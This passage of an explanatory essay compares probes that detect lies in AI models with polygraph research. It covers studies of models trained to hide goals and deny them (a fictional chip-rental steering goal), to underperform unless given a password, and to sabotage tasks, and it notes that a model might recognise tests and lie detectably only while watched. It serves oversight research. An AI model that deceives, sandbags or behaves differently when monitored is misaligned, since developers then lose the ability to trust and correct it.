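| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The two probes still tended to score lies higher than honest answers, as their index of 0.75 shows. But a threshold based on ordinary conversations worked badly for these models and lost much of that information. A developer who does not know what secret to expect would have difficulty choosing a better threshold.

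In October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues reported much better results. Their probes were larger, read several layers and many tokens at once, and were trained on about 153,000 conversations. They tested the probes on eight models with hidden goals, seven of which Cooney and colleagues had made. The index was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with secrets about gender, and 0.63 for the one that failed mathematics questions. The earlier failure was therefore at least partly due to weak detectors, and did not prove that the secrets had left no trace.

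Such a detector can still miss a secret, as it did with the eighth model. The researchers trained this model to steer business customers towards renting computer chips from Bird Labs, a fictional company, and to deny doing so. It behaved normally with non-paying users. When the instructions identified the user as a business customer, the probe caught 94 per cent of the model's false denials, with a false positive rate of 2 per cent. When they identified the user as non-paying, the probe flagged only 2 per cent of the same denials, no more than the share of honest denials it flagged.

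Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when dealing with non-paying users. If so, the probe was right about those answers, but a developer who tested the model only in that mode would still have missed the goal.

### Who decided which answers were lies

Polygraph field studies often rely on confessions to establish who was lying. To establish that a model lied, AI researchers must show that it stated something it believed to be false, but they have no direct record of its beliefs.

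Researchers often ask a model a question neutrally, ask it again under pressure, and count a changed answer as a lie. Smith and colleagues give examples of how this can go wrong. In one test, a model plays a secret service agent who must reassure the president about a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions, such as "I snap to attention", as though it were writing fiction. The test would count the answer as dishonest, but the model may not have been trying to deceive anyone.

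Instructions may also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then had great difficulty persuading it otherwise. Gemini's claim to be Qwen may therefore have been a sincere mistake, and if so, a lie detector would be correct to pass it.

Mislabelled answers can make a detector look better or worse than it is. When Hopkins and colleagues had another model review their labels, about 25 per cent changed. Cooney and colleagues used an automated reviewer to check part of Liars' Bench, a widely used set of honest and dishonest answers that Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025. The reviewer disagreed with 34 per cent of the labels it checked on answers labelled as lies. Kretschmar and colleagues had reported that detectors did little better than guessing in many of the benchmark's settings, but labelling errors may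 explain some of those failures.

Cooney and colleagues tried to verify what their models believed by reading the chain of thought, and kept only lies where the written reasoning revealed the secret. This creates a problem like the one with confessions, because the researchers selected cases that a reader of the reasoning could catch. A second model that read the same reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on those cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues used a similar filter when they tested their probes on hidden goals, though they removed the reasoning before running the probes. Neither study can show how well a detector would do on a model that never wrote its secret down.

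Hollinsworth and colleagues mostly avoided judging a model's beliefs by using training statements that contradicted something earlier in the same conversation, such as an assistant's claim that its wrong answer was accurate. They estimated that fewer than 1 per cent of these labels were wrong. However, other models had written almost all the answers, so they trained the probes mainly on lies that the model under test had not generated.

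Most of the test lies were staged, like the mock crimes in polygraph research. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on agents that sabotaged computing tasks, but the researchers had instructed the agents to carry out a hidden side task. In one set of 14 scenarios, their best probe had an index of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions. This is good evidence that probes can detect sabotage as it happens, but it does not show that they would detect sabotage that a model had planned on its own.

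Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on falsehoods that they had not planted. Models developed in China often repeat the Chinese government's position on sensitive political subjects, but sometimes answer truthfully. The researchers asked six such models 90 questions, and all four types of probe had an index of at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest. The researchers left out answers that the judging model did not rate as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, which made the task easier. The falsehoods also concerned politics rather than the models' own aims.

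None of these experiments tested a model known to have developed a hidden aim in ordinary training and concealed it throughout. Cooney and colleagues say researchers have no such model. The models with planted secrets consistently deny them, but most were given brief extra training to do so, and many reason about the secret openly in their chain of thought.

### What a probe may be detecting instead

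A high probe score, like a polygraph response, can have causes other than lying. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues asked three models to play characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They tested eight earlier probes on the resulting 8,916 answers, counting an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model said out of character.

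Most of the probes seemed to work at first. With Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, most had an index between 0.86 and 0.94. But all the false answers, and none of the true ones, came with instructions to play a character, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instructions. When true and false answers followed the same instructions, the index of the "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33.

In a further test, the researchers asked the model a sum, such as 7 + 6, and told it to put the answer in square brackets. They then supplied a correct answer in round brackets, "(13)", and a wrong one in square brackets, "[11]". Nearly all the earlier probes rated the correct answer as more deceptive. They had apparently learned to detect disobedience, because a model trained to be honest usually breaks a rule when it lies.

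This could be dangerous in a detector meant to find hidden aims, because a model that followed a harmful instruction might look honest and one that refused might look deceptive.

von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on examples in which telling the truth meant disobeying an instruction. Its index on the role-playing answers was 0.98, and it stayed there when both kinds of answer followed the same instructions. It also passed the brackets test perfectly, but they had designed its training to remove that weakness. The study shows that researchers can correct a fault in a probe once they have found it. It can't show how many faults remain.

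### What a pass is worth when deception is rare

Most answers from a model in everyday use are honest, so a detector, like a screening polygraph, has to keep false positives low. This can make it miss much of the deception. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of AI agents under pressure, a probe for false statements had an index of 0.979. It caught 56.8 per cent of the deceptive runs when the threshold allowed 2 per cent false positives, but only 18.9 per cent at 1 per cent.

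Suppose a developer uses a probe with those rates to check 100,000 answers, 100 of which are deceptive:

| | 2% false positives | 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers caught | 57 | 19 |
| Deceptive answers passed | 43 | 81 |
| Honest answers flagged | 1,998 | 999 |
| Chance that a passed answer is deceptive | 1 in 2,270 | 1 in 1,220 |

Before the test, the chance that any one answer was deceptive was 1 in 1,000. If the threshold allows 1 per cent false positives, a pass lowers that chance by less than a fifth.

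The accuracy index does not show how sharply the detection rate falls at lower false positive rates. In the two-curve model that the National Research Council used for the polygraph, a test with an index of 0.979 would catch about 79 per cent of deceivers at a 2 per cent false positive rate and 71 per cent at 1 per cent. The comparison with *AgentDecept* is rough, because *AgentDecept* measured false positives on single turns of a conversation and detections on whole runs. But it is a good reason to ask for the detection rate at the threshold a developer would use.

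False positives can also rise when a detector is used on material unlike its training data. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group as *Telling FIBS*, used a probe to send suspicious answers to more careful reviewers during a model's training. When the probe was trained on one kind of conversation and used on another, its false positive rate could become too high to be practical.

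Before releasing a model, a developer also wants to know whether it has a hidden aim. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that a model has a secret like the Bird Labs one. If the developer asks about it in the business-customer mode, where the probe catches 94 per cent of false denials, a pass lowers the chance to about 1 in 150. In the other mode, the chance is still 1 in 10 after a pass.

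Even the better result depends on asking about the right goal, which the researchers could name in their questions because they had planted it. A developer looking for an unknown goal would have to guess what to ask about, much as an examiner can't use a concealed information test to identify an applicant's handler without already knowing the handler's name.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two uses for these detectors. The first is to guide a wider investigation, where even a moderately accurate detector can suggest what to look at next. The second is to support a claim such as "there is less than a 5 per cent chance that this model believes it has a dangerous goal". In June 2026 they concluded that the first use was plausible and the second was far from achievable. The October results make the first use more promising but do not remove the obstacles to the second.

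### What direct access to a model adds

Unlike a polygraph, a probe measures the calculations that produce the answer. In one experiment, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues compared two models that both denied having the same hidden goal, though only one had it. With the reasoning removed, the conversations had the same structure, so a reader could not have told which denial was false. The probe separated the false denials from the true ones with an index of 0.995, catching 94 per cent of the lies with 3 per cent false positives.

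No polygraph study offers anything comparable. A simpler measure did about as well as the probe on hidden goals in general. The researchers asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and measured how strongly it favoured admitting a lie over denying it. The median index over the eight models was 0.913 for this measure and 0.908 for the probe. Developers may therefore get much of the benefit without reading a model's inner layers, at least with models that still lean towards admitting the truth.

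Access to the inner layers has also been less useful in open-ended searches. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and had an AI investigator question them. The investigator could make ten guesses about each model. With conversation alone, at least one guess was right 35.5 per cent of the time. The best additional tool raised this to 58 per cent. It used a second model to write many different openings for the model being tested to continue.

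Tools that read or altered the models' internal activity helped less. On one of the easier groups of models, they raised the success rate from about 40 to 47 per cent on average, but they often did not help on harder ones. One tool, meant to push a model's internal activity towards honesty, lowered the overall rate to 22.3 per cent. These tools were not lie-detecting probes, so the result does not contradict the success of *Telling FIBS*, but it shows that an investigator may have internal evidence and still fail to interpret it.

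Deception may also have no single internal sign. Smith and colleagues point out that a probe can generalise only if different lies have something in common inside the model. They thought it quite possible that simple, reflexive lies have separate causes. The poor results on unfamiliar lies fit that view, although the larger probes of October 2026 suggest that many lies share something detectable.

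### Repeat tests and known secrets

A person who takes a polygraph remembers the questions and may get used to them, but a developer can restart a model from the same state as often as necessary, so that it has no memory of earlier tests. Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, ran their investigator 16 times on each model with each set of tools. A developer can also change one word of a question to see what difference it makes.

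Repeating a test removes chance errors but not lasting ones, as with the polygraph. A thousand tests of the Bird Labs model in its non-paying mode would keep failing to detect its goal. Varying the situation is more useful. For the model that deliberately failed mathematics questions, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues raised the index from 0.63 to 0.93 by including an example of the hidden behaviour in the conversation, though they already knew what the behaviour was.

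A model might also recognise that it is being tested. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who had probably written the instructions in a standard honesty test, it often suggested an AI safety researcher. Cooney and colleagues warn that a capable model could make its lies easy to detect during testing and use subtler ones later. In that case, more tests would increase a developer's confidence in the detector without making it more reliable.

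By planting secrets in AI models, developers can test subjects known to be hiding something alongside honest ones. Polygraph examiners have never had such subjects in large numbers. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to underperform unless given a password. Each model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one task, which proved that it had not lost the ability. The team could also submit harmless models designed to provoke false positives.

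If a detector misses secrets that its users planted, they know not to trust a pass, but finding those secrets doesn't show how it would do on one that arose in some other way. The password proves that a model can do better, but not that it knows it is hiding anything. Cooney and colleagues quote the researchers who ran that game saying that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

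Sheshadri and colleagues found that models with planted behaviours were easier to investigate when they had been trained on documents describing the behaviour than when they had been trained on examples of it. Training can also teach a model to escape a detector, but Cooney and colleagues tested no models trained to do this. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which describes earlier experiments of this kind, says it is unclear whether tools that help to uncover planted behaviours would help as much with behaviours that arise naturally.
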